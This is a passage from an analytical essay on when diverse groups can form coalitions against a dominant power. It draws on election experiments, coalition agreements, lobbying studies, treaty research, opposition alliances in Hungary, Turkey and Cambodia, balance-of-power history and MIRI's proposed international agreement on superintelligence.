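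Politicians seem to have seen the same weakness. The ruling coalition warned voters about a DAP government and, according to Gandhi and Ong's interviewees, gave PAS money to run in more than 150 constituencies. In January 2018, Pakatan Harapan announced that Mahathir would be prime minister and that a Malay Muslim from a third party would be his deputy. The alliance won that May with 113 of the 222 seats. Gandhi and Ong calculated that it would have lost between 5 and 12 of those seats, and its majority, if 30 per cent of Bersatu's voters had deserted. Those deserters would have been only about 7 per cent of the alliance's voters. The experiment can't show that the announcement kept them, because no comparable alliance went into the election without such an announcement.

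### What people will give up to defend a rule

Graham and Svolik's data also give a rough estimate of how much policy people will give up to defend democracy. To avoid an undemocratic candidate, a typical respondent would accept an economic policy that was worse by about half the distance between their best and worst options. The figure for social policy was similar. But this wasn't enough to make the typical respondent vote for the other party. In real elections, crossing party lines usually means accepting worse policies on several issues at once, which helps explain why respondents punished undemocratic candidates less as the hypothetical contests became more realistic.

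This suggests that a coalition can ask its members for a moderate sacrifice on one issue, but that groups who disagree on almost every issue will find it much harder to stay together. Leaving a dispute out of a minimal platform also doesn't reduce the sacrifice if members expect a partner to settle that dispute after winning. Bersatu's supporters saw no DAP policies and learned only that the DAP would supply the prime minister.

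A few committed people can still decide the outcome if the two sides are evenly matched. Each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so a loss of 3.5 points can overturn a lead of about 7. Only 5 per cent of US House districts had a result that close in 2016, and 15 per cent in 2018. In the rest, the majority party's candidate could have broken one of these rules and probably still won.

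Most people in these experiments seem to have valued basic rules or fair treatment, and some gave up money or preferred policies to defend them. But too few did so for that commitment to reliably unite groups with strongly opposed policies, especially when a power-seeker offers one of them a better deal. An alliance that needs such groups will probably have to reduce what each expects to lose, for example by agreeing in advance who will govern if it wins and which disputed policies the winners will leave alone.

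## Statistical records: do broader coalitions and treaties contain less?

In theory, widening a coalition shortens its platform if every member has a veto and nobody trades, but members who trade can end up with a very long one. Governments, lobbying alliances and treaties leave written records, so researchers can check which happens when the stakes are real. Alliances that never formed are missing from these records, so the data probably understate how hard it is for very different groups to agree.

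### Which governments form

Governments in parliamentary democracies can be oversized, minimal winning or minority. A minimal winning government would lose its majority if any member party left. A minority government holds less than half the seats and survives because enough other parties tolerate it. Roughly a third of governments in postwar democracies have been minority ones. Using data from eleven democracies, Crombez tested the idea that a large, central party needs fewer partners and found support for it.

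The number of parties in a government is a poor guide to how many groups have to agree. A minority government needs outside votes to pass a budget, so the coalition behind its policies may be broader than its cabinet.

Statistical studies treat each government as a choice among all the combinations of parties that could have formed. Lanny Martin and Randolph Stevenson found in 2001 that a combination was more likely to take office if it was minimal winning and if its parties were ideologically close. Having governed together also seemed to matter. Martin and Stevenson (2010) report that their earlier study found outgoing coalitions returned to office immediately about 35 per cent of the time. This would rarely happen by chance, since politicians had on average about 470 combinations to choose from in a dataset of 402 government formations in 17 democracies. Partners who have already worked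 together may trust each other more easily, although some coalitions probably return just because the election hardly changed the distribution of seats.

The exact estimates should be treated with some caution, because the usual statistical model assumes that adding one more possible government doesn't change the relative odds of the others. Suppose a left-wing and a right-wing government are equally likely, and a tiny new party makes a second, nearly identical left-wing government possible. This new option should mostly reduce the chances of the first left-wing government, but in the model it reduces the chances of both original governments equally. *New Empirical Strategies for the Study of Parliamentary Government Formation* (2017) showed that the assumption often fails and that the usual test for such failures tends to miss them.

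If parties with similar positions are more likely to govern together, records of governments contain few coalitions between parties that are very far apart. The records can still show whether more divided governments agree on less.

### Why distant partners write more down

Many coalition governments start by negotiating an agreement about what they will do in office. Indridason and Kristinsson found in *Making words count* (2013) that cabinets which were less likely to be cohesive made more use of these agreements. Wolfgang Müller and Kaare Strøm had already found in 2008 that parties were more likely to negotiate one when their preferences diverged, when they faced more uncertainty and when they had more reason to fear opportunism. These findings are evidence against the idea that diversity always shortens platforms, because the least united governments would then write the shortest agreements,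 or none.

The explanation starts with the freedom ministers have. A cabinet can't decide everything collectively, so it delegates decisions to individual ministers, who may depart from what their coalition partners wanted. A dispute left out of a campaign platform can stay unsettled, but in a government somebody has to settle it, usually the minister in charge if there is no agreement.

The fairground groups disagreed about how much of the site to build on. Suppose the neighbours, who want 20 per cent, and the shopkeepers, who want 70, win the council together, and a shopkeeper chairs the planning committee. Without a written agreement, the chair can build on 70 per cent, 50 points more than the neighbours want. A clause fixing the figure at 45 would halve that gap, and the neighbours might refuse to join the council without it. Now suppose the unions, who want 50 per cent, govern with the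 sports club, which wants 55. If someone from the sports club chairs the committee, the unions lose at most 5 points, so they would have little reason to negotiate a clause.

Klüver, Bäck and Krauss tested this kind of argument in *Coalition Agreements as Control Devices* (2023), using 229 agreements from 24 Western and Eastern European countries between 1945 and 2015. They argue that parties use agreements to control their partners, and negotiate about an issue only when they disagree on it and all consider it important. Such an agreement would be nearly the opposite of a minimal shared platform, because a government has most to gain from writing down the things its members would fight over.

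Partners who care about different subjects can also avoid a fight by sharing out the ministries. If the churches run the schools and the shopkeepers run the tax office, each gets its way on what it cares about most. This logroll needs hardly any text. Klüver and Krauss (2022), in *Cabinet Formation and Coalition Governance*, found that agreements were shorter and less comprehensive where parties held the ministries that matched their priorities. A short agreement can therefore cover a great deal of policy, so page count is an imperfect measure of how much the partners have settled.

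Coalition partners can write a detailed policy into their agreement at the start, or write in a procedure for settling disputes later. *Let's Just Agree to Disagree* (Bowler, Bräuninger and colleagues, 2016) studied this choice in German state governments between 1990 and 2013. They theorise that coalitions lean towards procedures when the partners are ideologically far apart and differ in size. This qualifies the finding that distant partners write more, because some of what they write may postpone the disagreement. Even so, a procedure establishes who decides when the partners can't agree, which a slogan leaves open.

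According to Klüver and colleagues, coalition agreements contain conflict effectively only when the parties have negotiated a compromise on precisely the issues that divide them, so a long agreement on matters that everybody already supports would presumably do little. Agreements also seem to help with the shared budget, where each minister gains from spending that all the parties have to pay for. Indridason and Kristinsson cite research by Bäck and colleagues showing that agreements help coalitions with several members manage this problem.

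The benefits of coalition agreements vary with the type of government. *Coalition agreements and governments' policy-making productivity* (2023) used more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit and the OECD to track economic reforms in Western Europe. Ideological conflict within a cabinet reduced the number of reforms, but by less when the parties had an agreement. Agreements increased reform in minimal winning governments and made less difference in minority and oversized ones. Minority governments have to bargain with parties that didn't sign the agreement, which may explain part of this.

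These studies are the best evidence against a general rule that diverse coalitions agree on less. They cover many countries and decades, and their explanation fits what politicians gain from each clause. But party leaders have staff, weeks to negotiate, and the prospect of ministries and salaries if they succeed. They have also usually chosen partners they can work with. A temporary alliance of churches, unions and shopkeepers has few of these advantages, so the results don't show that it could negotiate a forty-page agreement.

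### When unlike groups lobby together

A lobbying alliance usually seeks one decision from someone outside it. Its members don't gain power over one another by winning, so they can leave most of their disputes unsettled. Early studies found that lobbying in an alliance made no difference to success, or that allied groups did worse. Later studies compared different kinds of alliance to see which do better.

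*When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) explains that alliances between unlike groups have both drawbacks and benefits. A business association and an environmental charity, for example, have to work harder to coordinate, and each risks its reputation with its own supporters. But policymakers who see the two together can infer that different parts of society have reached a consensus. The paper tested this on 50 issues in five European countries and found that diverse alliances were more successful on issues that attracted a lot of attention, while alliances of similar groups did better on issues that attracted little.

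One plausible reason is that politicians care more about broad support when the public is watching. On an obscure technical rule, cooperating with a stranger is still difficult, but showing broad support has less influence. This is a problem for people who want to stop a gradual power grab, because a ruler who proceeds through dull administrative changes keeps public attention low, which is when a broad alliance has the least advantage.

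In the US Congress, broad support seems to help a bill early in its life. Committees have time for only some bills, and the members who set the agenda prefer not to use it on a bill that will fail later. Geoffrey Lorenz examined organisations' positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters represented a variety of industries, causes and other interests. Having many supporters of the same kind didn't have this effect, nor did having supporters who gave a lot of money to campaigns. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz explains that divided government changes the kind of support a bill needs, since both parties have to accept it. The association with diversity was stronger under divided government and for bills from the majority party.

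Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined whether diversity also helps coalitions influence officials. US federal agencies publish proposed rules and invite comments, which several organisations can sign together. Dwidar analysed such joint comments on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions made up of different types of organisation. Having partners from both sides of party politics did not help, nor did having many business members.

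In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Dwidar said that an alliance between Sony and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, would be diverse in type, while one between the ACLU and the National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights, would be bipartisan. Dwidar found that the diverse alliances had much more influence, but that bipartisan or better-resourced ones did not. Agencies may learn more from partners with different knowledge than from those with different politics. Whatever the reason, political distance between allies isn't valuable in itself, and an alliance that recruits across party lines purely for show might gain little from the officials it is trying to persuade.

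None of these studies measures how much the partners agreed on. They show that a narrow joint request can succeed because unlike groups make it, but not that unlike groups always make narrow requests. Another study by Dwidar, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (2021), gives an example of an alliance adding to what its members ask for separately. It covers groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. Such groups often neglect members who face several disadvantages at once, such as poor Native women. In comments submitted between 2004 and 2014, the groups were more likely to speak up for these people when they lobbied together. Two groups may overlap on a subject that is marginal to each, so their joint platform can include something that both had left out of their own.

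### Why a treaty with many members might ask for little

States also form coalitions when they sign treaties. A treaty is deep if it requires members to change their behaviour a lot, and broad if many states join. The usual view is that a treaty can't easily be both.

The economist Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, started from the fact that no third party can enforce such a treaty, so a state joins only if it gains by joining. It may prefer to stay out and enjoy the cleaner air that others pay for. In a simplified example, ten identical countries can each cut their pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut gives every country, including the one that makes it, a benefit of *b*. Treaty members make the cuts only if their combined benefit from each cut exceeds its cost, so a treaty with *k* members works only if *kb* is greater than 10.

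| Benefit *b* to each country from one cut | Countries that join | Total gain with the treaty | Total gain if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 90 | 300 |
| 2.1 | 5 | 55 | 110 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the first row, three members each receive 12 and pay 10, so each gains 2. If one left, the other two would stop cutting, and the country that left would lose its gain. A fourth country gets 12 by staying out and would get only 16 − 10 = 6 by joining, so it stays out. All ten join only in the last row, where every member is indispensable and there is very little to gain.

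*International environmental agreements reconsidered*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reaches a similar conclusion. When a problem involves a great many countries, they can sustain cooperation only if it brings a small gain. Its example of success is the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had to satisfy only four countries. The VoxEU column *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* says that climate negotiators have since confirmed Barrett's prediction repeatedly.

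In later work, Barrett argued that countries can often do better with a modest treaty that everybody joins than with an ambitious one that only a few join. If all ten countries in the first row made 40 per cent of the full cut, they would gain 120 in total, compared with 90 when three countries make the full cut.

The ten countries want exactly the same thing, so diversity has nothing to do with this result. Few join because each would like the others to pay. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) make the argument about diversity in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. For example, if eleven states each prefer a different pollution limit and choose one by majority vote, they end up with the sixth strictest. If only the five strictest states belong, they get the third strictest. The paper therefore recommends starting with the keenest states and admitting others as they become more willing,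 and it supports this with evidence from the European Union and twenty environmental treaties.

### Different terms for different members

The vote among eleven states produces a shallow treaty because all of them have to adopt the same limit. In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) considered treaties without that requirement. If two states are willing to cut pollution sharply and a third is not, letting the first two pollute more does nothing to attract the third. The third state wants permission for its own pollution, so the treaty can give it a looser limit and keep strict limits for the other two.

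In Gilligan's numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2. One of the four proposes a treaty that sets a separate limit for each member.

| Who belongs to the treaty | Proposer emits | Three other keen states emit, each | Reluctant state emits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| The four keen states | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
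| All five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

Admitting the reluctant state leads three of the others to cut their emissions much further, because they benefit so much from its reduction that the proposer can ask more of them in return. The proposer emits slightly more, which is one advantage of writing the first draft.

The model depends on the assumption that no treaty takes effect until every invited state has accepted it, so no state can stay out and still benefit. Barrett would not accept this assumption. The reluctant state would be better off if the other four went ahead without it, a limitation Gilligan acknowledges. Offering different terms can therefore accommodate members who want different things, but a group that can benefit from a coalition's success without helping may still not join.

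Gilligan's historical examples fit the argument. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 per cent of the world's market economies, and its founders welcomed protectionist countries such as India. Members could keep different tariffs. By contrast, countries that share a currency must share one monetary policy, and when Europeans planned a common currency, they argued about letting a "hard core" go first. Similarly, some European countries had to raise their duties on frozen chicken to match a common external tariff, which led to a trade dispute with the United States known as the Chicken War.

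A campaign alliance can use the same idea. The churches might lend their halls, the shopkeepers pay for posters, and the unions supply volunteers. But all three have to make the same demand, because the council can't stop the casino for the churches and allow it for everyone else.

### What 211 treaties show

Few researchers have tested the trade-off on a large number of treaties. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. The totals ranged from 1 to 180. The researchers read each text for certain features and estimated how each feature was related to the number of ratifications, allowing for the treaty's age and subject.

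| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| A secretariat of its own | −34% |
| Monitoring | +6%, could be chance |
| Enforcement | +6%, could be chance |
| A procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Financial or technical help for all members | +79% |
| Help for developing countries | +648% |

Precise targets seem to deter countries from joining, as the usual view predicts, but monitoring and enforcement don't. Treaties that offer help or a way to settle disputes attract many more members. These results were similar for rich and poor countries and for democracies and autocracies. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer combined specific targets with enforcement and a fund for poorer countries, and 164 countries had ratified it. Paying members to accept a demanding treaty is a form of trade, so this fits the theory that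 logrolling lets a broad coalition do more.

The last row of the table may reflect more than the effect of money, because negotiators are most likely to offer help to developing countries in treaties that need nearly every country to join. Bernauer and colleagues recognise this problem but couldn't remove it. They also note that many enforcement clauses may be too weak to deter anyone.

The biggest limitation is that Bernauer and colleagues studied ratification, which comes after negotiators have settled the text. If negotiators had already removed whatever the most reluctant states objected to, the remaining text would show little sign of a trade-off between participation and strong obligations. Critics say this happened with a plan to protect the Mediterranean, where states reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping. Bernauer and colleagues accept that they probably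 underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries, and that the toughest problems may never reach a treaty.

Research on trade agreements suggests that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments depends on timing. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, notes that the few comparisons of different organisations have found little support for the trade-off, but suggests that one may appear within an organisation as its membership grows. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off exists in a large group's first agreement, because the states' preferences differ so much, but not in follow-up agreements. If they are right, an alliance's platform is shortest when it first forms.

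### When a short platform is enough

The length of a platform seems to depend less on how different the members are than on what winning will let them do to one another. Minimal platforms are typical when groups want a single decision from somebody else and can part afterwards. When winning would put one member in charge of something another cares about, partners that differ widely tend to write long agreements, set up procedures for disputes or divide the posts among themselves. When members only have to contribute to a common goal, a broad coalition can keep an ambitious aim by using different duties and side payments, as long as groups that stay out can't get most of the benefits without contributing.

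An alliance that begins with a single demand against a power-seeker may end up governing. The evidence from coalition agreements suggests that its members should settle their biggest disagreements in writing before they take office. But those disagreements are also the most likely to break up the alliance before it wins, so its leaders have a strong reason to put off settling them.

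## Statistical records: does unity stop a dominant power?

Elections are the easiest place to check whether uniting helps an alliance win, because many rulers who harass journalists and control television still let opponents run against them. Political scientists call such governments competitive authoritarian. The contests are real, but the ruling party tilts them with intimidation, state money and sometimes fraud.

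### United oppositions at the polls

The best-known study is Howard and Roessler's *Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes* (2006). They wanted to explain "liberalizing electoral outcomes", which often bring in a government considerably less authoritarian than the last. They compared elections across countries and then looked closely at Kenya, where an alliance of regional and ethnic parties ended decades of one-party dominance in 2002. Opposition leaders' decision to form a coalition stood out as an explanation, and later researchers came to treat this as the study's main result.

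*Opposition Coalitions and Democratization by Election* (Wahman 2012) examined the same question using 251 authoritarian elections in 86 countries between 1973 and 2004. United oppositions did win more often, but the improvement in democracy was short-lived and came mostly from cases where the opposition took power. Part of the improvement was an artefact of measurement, because democracy indices tend to rise when an election changes the government. Anything that helps an opposition win will therefore appear to improve democracy, at least for a while. Kenya's winning alliance broke up in 2005. *How Oppositions Turn Authoritarian* (2025) reports that democracy stagnated or declined after half of more than 40 opposition victories in Africa.

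Even the effect of unity on winning is hard to establish, because parties may unite when they already expect to win. Suppose the opposition beats a weak ruler half the time and a strong one a tenth of the time, whether or not it unites. Parties will sacrifice more for an alliance with a real chance, so they unite in 60 of 100 elections against weak rulers and in only 10 of 100 against strong ones. United oppositions would then win 31 of 70 elections (44%) and divided ones 29 of 130 (22%), even though uniting had no effect.

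| | Against weak rulers | Against strong rulers | All elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| United oppositions | 30 wins in 60 | 1 win in 10 | 31 wins in 70 (44%) |
| Divided oppositions | 20 wins in 40 | 9 wins in 90 | 29 wins in 130 (22%) |

United oppositions win twice as often here, although uniting makes no difference at all.

In *Uniting Against Autocrats* (2012), a doctoral thesis covering 111 competitive authoritarian regimes, Wahman argues that parties form coalitions before an election because they have a prospect of defeating the government and because their policies differ from the government's. Some alliances therefore rest partly on a shared programme, while others exist mainly to get their members into office.

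Donno (2013), in *Elections and Democratization in Authoritarian Regimes*, separated competitive regimes, where rulers were weaker, from hegemonic ones, where the ruling party faced little serious competition. In elections between 1990 and 2007, Donno counted 18 transitions to electoral democracy in competitive regimes and seven in hegemonic ones. Donno argues that a weak ruler makes democratisation possible, but that it also takes pressure from an opposition coalition or from foreign governments that attach conditions to their support. If that's right, a comparison that ignores the ruler's weakness will overstate the effect of opposition unity.

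Win rates can also understate how much unity helps. Feldman and McCoy (2024), in *Bet on Big-Tent Opposition Electoral Coalitions to Defeat Democratic Backsliding*, looked at 80 national elections between 2013 and mid-2023 in which the incumbent leader or party had been eroding democracy. Oppositions with a full coalition won 50 per cent of the time, those with a partial one 13 per cent, and those with none 23 per cent. But oppositions tended to unite late. None formed a full coalition where the press was still in satisfactory condition, while one in four did where conditions for journalists were difficult or very serious. Many of these alliances therefore started from a worse position than the divided oppositions they are compared with, and an earlier alliance might have done better.

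Partial coalitions may have done worse than none because they were common where democracy had declined most, and in those countries every opposition strategy failed. Where the decline was mild or moderate, oppositions with a broad coalition won about three times as often as those without one. The sample is small, though, and the researchers counted only alliances that were unusual for the country, so ordinary partnerships between similar parties don't appear as coalitions.

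One bias makes alliances look more effective than they are and the other makes them look less effective, and we can't tell from the raw percentages which is larger. The most defensible reading is that uniting usually brings in more votes, but that these change the result mainly when the ruler is already beatable.

### The danger of nearly winning

Samet (2024), in *When you come at the king*, argues that winning more votes can endanger an opposition that still loses, because a ruler who only just survives an election has learned how strong the opposition is and still has the power to crush it. CDDRL's *A Dangerous Dilemma for Strong Oppositions Under Authoritarianism*, a summary from a Stanford University research centre, gives the figures. Samet analysed 286 elections between 1990 and 2022 in countries where the same leader or party had ruled for at least ten years. Coalitions took part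 in 58 of them, and power changed hands in only 28. The median coalition won 36 per cent of the vote, compared with 13 per cent for the median single party.

Where the ruler survived, a moderately strong opposition tended to go with some improvement in democracy. But when the opposition's share approached 50 per cent, democracy declined sharply in the following years. The opposition's share was less closely linked to repression and electoral fraud specifically, perhaps because rulers have other tools, such as keeping opponents off state television.

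Cambodia shows how this can happen. The strongest opposition party won 22 per cent of the vote in 2008. The two largest opposition parties merged before the 2013 election and won about 45 per cent. The prime minister, Hun Sen, at first made concessions, including a reform of the election commission. After the opposition did well again in the 2017 local elections, the government dissolved the merged party and arrested the party's leaders or drove them abroad. Hun Sen's allies ran unopposed in 2018.

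A ruler facing a rising opposition might have cracked down even without a close result, so the statistics don't prove that the near miss caused the crackdown. But they do suggest a risk that win rates don't measure. If an alliance has only one good chance, losing with 45 per cent may leave its members worse off than if they had stayed apart and won 20 per cent, and a party that foresees this has good reason to hesitate.

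### When division helps

The Cambodian government could remove most of its opposition by banning one party. Several separate organisations would have been harder to ban at once, which is one possible advantage of staying divided. *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede* (Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham, 2011) found another in self-determination disputes, where governments made concessions more often to internally divided movements than to united ones. By offering limited autonomy to a moderate faction, a government can strengthen it against its rivals and learn what the rest would accept. However, concessions to united movements were more likely to end the dispute.

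Whether that counts as success depends on what the movement wants. A regional parliament is worth having for people who seek self-rule, even if it falls short of independence. But a movement trying to stop somebody from taking power may lose because one faction accepts a concession, as the churches and unions could if the casino company bought off the shopkeepers.

Peter Krause's *Rebel Power* (2017) compares the Palestinian, Zionist, Algerian and Irish national movements and reaches a different conclusion about unity. Krause argues that a movement's success depends on how strength is distributed among its organisations. Movements with one dominant organisation did best, while those with several strong ones did badly. A formal alliance among the strong organisations didn't help much, because each still cared about who would rule after independence.

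Suppose, for example, that a movement has a 50 per cent chance of victory, and leading the new state is worth 10. If two equal organisations cooperate, each has an even chance of leading if the movement wins, so each can expect 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5. If one undermines the other, the infighting cuts the movement's chance of victory to 40 per cent but raises that organisation's chance of leading after a victory to 80 per cent, so it can expect 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2. Both organisations therefore have an incentive to undermine each other.

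An organisation already 95 per cent sure of leading has an expected payoff of 4.75 if it concentrates on the common enemy. If it attacks its small rivals instead, its expected payoff is at most 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it leaves them alone. The rivals are too far behind to gain much from attacking it.

*Divided opposition*, a study of parties in electoral autocracies, seems to contradict this. It argues that inequality in money, organisation and leadership breeds distrust between opposition parties, and that protests and elections strain them further. Both claims could be true if the trouble comes from intermediate inequality, when one party is strong enough to frighten the others but too weak to do without them.

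Dominance also has a drawback. If a movement wins because one organisation is much stronger than the rest, nobody inside it can hold that organisation to its promises afterwards.

### Hungary in 2022 and 2026

Hungary's opposition has tried both arrangements against the same prime minister, Viktor Orbán. His party, Fidesz, took office in 2010 and used its two-thirds majorities to rewrite the constitution and the electoral system. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (2026), from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), describes the rules. Of the 199 seats, 106 go to the candidate who comes first in each constituency and 93 to party lists, with a compensation mechanism that has repeatedly favoured the largest party. A party needs candidates in at least 71 constituencies to register a national list. Small parties therefore have a strong reason to combine.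 But a coalition of three or more parties needs 15 per cent of the vote to enter parliament on its list, compared with 5 per cent for a single party.

In 2022 six Hungarian opposition parties, from the left-liberal Democratic Coalition to the formerly far-right Jobbik, ran together against Fidesz. Polls had at times suggested a close race, but Fidesz won about 54 per cent of the vote and 135 seats, and the alliance won about 34 per cent and 57 seats.

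*Why Oppositions Lose Together and Win Alone* (Şar and Musil, 2026) traces the defeat to three problems. During the primary to choose a candidate for prime minister, two mayors who wanted to stop the front-runner spent days arguing about which of them should withdraw. Some Jobbik voters disliked the alliance with the left and moved to the far-right party Our Homeland. The alliance also struggled to produce a common platform or a consistent message. When its candidate suggested that Hungary could send military support to Ukraine, Orbán used the remark to present the opposition as a danger to peace.

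Four years later a single party, Tisza, beat him. Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz official, had taken over the tiny party in 2024. On 12 April 2026 Tisza won 53.2 per cent of the vote and 141 seats, while Fidesz won 38.6 per cent and 52 seats, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). Tisza's 71 per cent of the seats was enough to change the constitution.

Opposition voters combined more completely in this victory than in 2022, but they did so behind one organisation, Tisza, without a bargain between party leaders. *How Opposition Strategies Interact under Electoral Autocracy* (Ishikawa, 2026) records that the green party LMP stood aside so as not to endanger a change of regime, and that the liberal party Momentum withdrew after Tisza announced that it would run. The Socialists said they lacked candidates and volunteers. Only five national lists remained,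 the fewest since 1990.

Researchers and commentators have offered several explanations for the change, and nearly all the conditions they mention changed at the same time.

| Explanation | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Partners disagreed in public | One message about corruption and national renewal, with few policy details |
| Leader | A mayor who emerged from a bruising primary | A defector from Fidesz |
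| Local organisation | Weak outside the cities | Long rural tours and a network of volunteer groups |
| Economy | Before most of the downturn | After years of high inflation and weak growth |
| Electoral rules | Large bonus for the winner | Much the same, with some boundaries redrawn |

Ésik (2026), in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*, considers ambiguity necessary for holding so many protest voters together. Tisza's 250-page programme, published about a month before the vote, had no detailed policy blueprints, and Magyar named few future ministers. This resembles a minimal platform, except that voters knew Magyar would settle the many questions left open, even if they didn't know how. When an alliance leaves a dispute open, voters have to guess which partner will settle it, and the Malaysian survey showed how much that can put them off. The Turkish opposition had tried the opposite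 of ambiguity in 2023, with a joint document containing some 2,000 goals, but never turned it into a message voters could follow.

Magyar's past also protected him. Fidesz called him left-wing, as it had called every other opponent, but he was a conservative who had been given public posts by Orbán's own government. Ishikawa points out that attacking him drew attention to those appointments. But defectors can be just as useful to a broad alliance. Sri Lanka's health minister, Maithripala Sirisena, left the government and led such an alliance to defeat the president in 2015.

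Local organisation probably mattered most in the countryside, where jobs often depended on Fidesz mayors and people kept their opinions to themselves. Magyar toured the country for 80 days in 2025, and supporters formed local groups called Tisza Islands. Ésik describes Tisza signs appearing in the windows of ordinary homes and voters realising that their neighbours shared their resentment. This is close to what Kuran's theory predicts, although such evidence is easy to find once the result is known.

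The economic explanation does not depend on a theory of coalitions. Political Capital argues that economic crises had weakened Orbán's majority until he could no longer conceal the discontent. Ésik thinks that Fidesz mostly kept its base but was overwhelmed by new voters, and OSW's *Elections in Hungary*, from a Polish research institute, also found that turnout rose most where Tisza expected to do well. But Fidesz's own vote fell too. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) gives it 2,458,337 list votes in the final count, about 340,000, or roughly one eighth, fewer than the 2.8 million that Ésik credits it with in 2022. Turnout meanwhile reached a record 79.56 per cent.

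The electoral rules explain the size of Tisza's majority better than the victory itself. They helped Tisza once it had overtaken Fidesz, as they had helped Fidesz when it was the largest party. D&T's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority* (2026) reports that Tisza won 96 of the 106 constituencies. But by giving the smaller parties a reason to stand aside, the rules may also have contributed to the consolidation that made the victory possible.

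Two elections with this many differences can't show which explanation is right. But they do disprove the claim that only a formal alliance of many parties can remove such a ruler. They also show that an opposition can win despite severe democratic decline. Poland's opposition parties did so in October 2023, with a pact for the Senate but no coalition in the lower house until after the vote.

Şar and Musil support their argument with a second case, Turkey, where a broad alliance lost to President Erdoğan in 2023 and the Republican People's Party (CHP) won the local elections a year later without a national alliance. But they chose the two countries because both showed the same reversal, and they acknowledge that alliances had removed entrenched governments in Slovakia, Croatia, Kenya and Malaysia. The CHP's victory was also only local, and the authorities have since removed 22 of its mayors.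 The most prominent, Ekrem İmamoğlu of Istanbul, has been in prison since March 2025. Stratfor (2026) reported that the party's former leader, Özgür Özel, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving to found a new party. Relying on a single strong party avoids bargaining between alliance partners, but it also lets a ruler weaken the opposition by attacking that one party.

Hungary's opposition might not have been able to skip the alliance and go straight to Tisza. Şar and Musil suggest that the alliance's failure in 2022 discredited the older parties and so left room for a new one. If the six parties had never formed the alliance, some of them might have been strong enough in 2026 to refuse to stand aside.

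### Do states combine against the strongest?

States cannot vote a dominant rival out of power, and no court can enforce their promises to one another. Balance-of-power theory predicts that they will still form alliances or arm themselves when one state threatens to dominate the rest. Scholars long drew most of their evidence from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

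*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) looked further back, with eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years and including ancient Assyria, Rome, India and China. It concluded that international systems had no general tendency towards balance. Rivals sometimes checked the rising power, but in other cases it conquered them. The Chinese state of Qin defeated its last six rivals one after another by 221 BC, making separate deals with some while it attacked others.

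The reasons for failure are familiar from the games between a ruler and two groups. Each state would rather let others fight, and it may not know which neighbour is the real danger or may accept a good offer. The researchers also stressed the importance of whether a conqueror can administer what it takes, which alliances can't control. Each conquest strengthens a state that can absorb it, but one that can't may stop growing even if nobody resists it.

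In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), the political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson examined great-power alliances over five centuries and found that the kind of power matters too. European states often combined against the strongest land power on the continent. They were much less likely to combine against the leading sea power, and the opposing alliances became fewer and smaller when naval strength was more concentrated. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that a large army next door can take a state's territory, whereas a sea power mostly wants access to markets.

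These results don't rule out a limited version of the theory. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a scholar's summary of a review of four books, concludes that the stronger versions cannot survive the evidence, though a weak one might. States sometimes balance against a dominant power, but its existence isn't enough to predict that they will.

A country far ahead in AI might look like either kind of power. If it used its systems to run fleets of drones on its neighbours' borders, the European record suggests that they would resist. If it sold cheap medicine and software to everyone, other governments might prefer to be customers, and its lead could grow without provoking an alliance. Other governments could also build stronger AI of their own, which would be a form of balancing but would speed up the technology's development.

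### The wartime analogy for superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it can be developed safely. It has proposed an international agreement, probably led by the United States and China. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) addresses why rivals would sign by citing seven wartime alliances between states or factions that distrusted or had recently fought one another.

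| Alliance | Common enemy | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Hellenic League | Persia | 481–479 BC |
| Holy League | Ottoman Empire | 1571–1573 |
| Crimean War alliance | Russia | 1854–1856 |
| First World War Allies | Central Powers | 1914–1918 |
| Second World War Allies | Axis | 1939–1945 |
| Chinese Nationalists and Communists | Japan | 1936–1946 |
| Coalition against ISIS | Islamic State | 2014–2019 |

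The list supports one claim well, which is that bitter rivals can cooperate when they fear something else more, as Churchill, a committed anti-communist, did with the Soviet Union. A bad fallback outcome has this effect, and MIRI believes the fallback here is human extinction.

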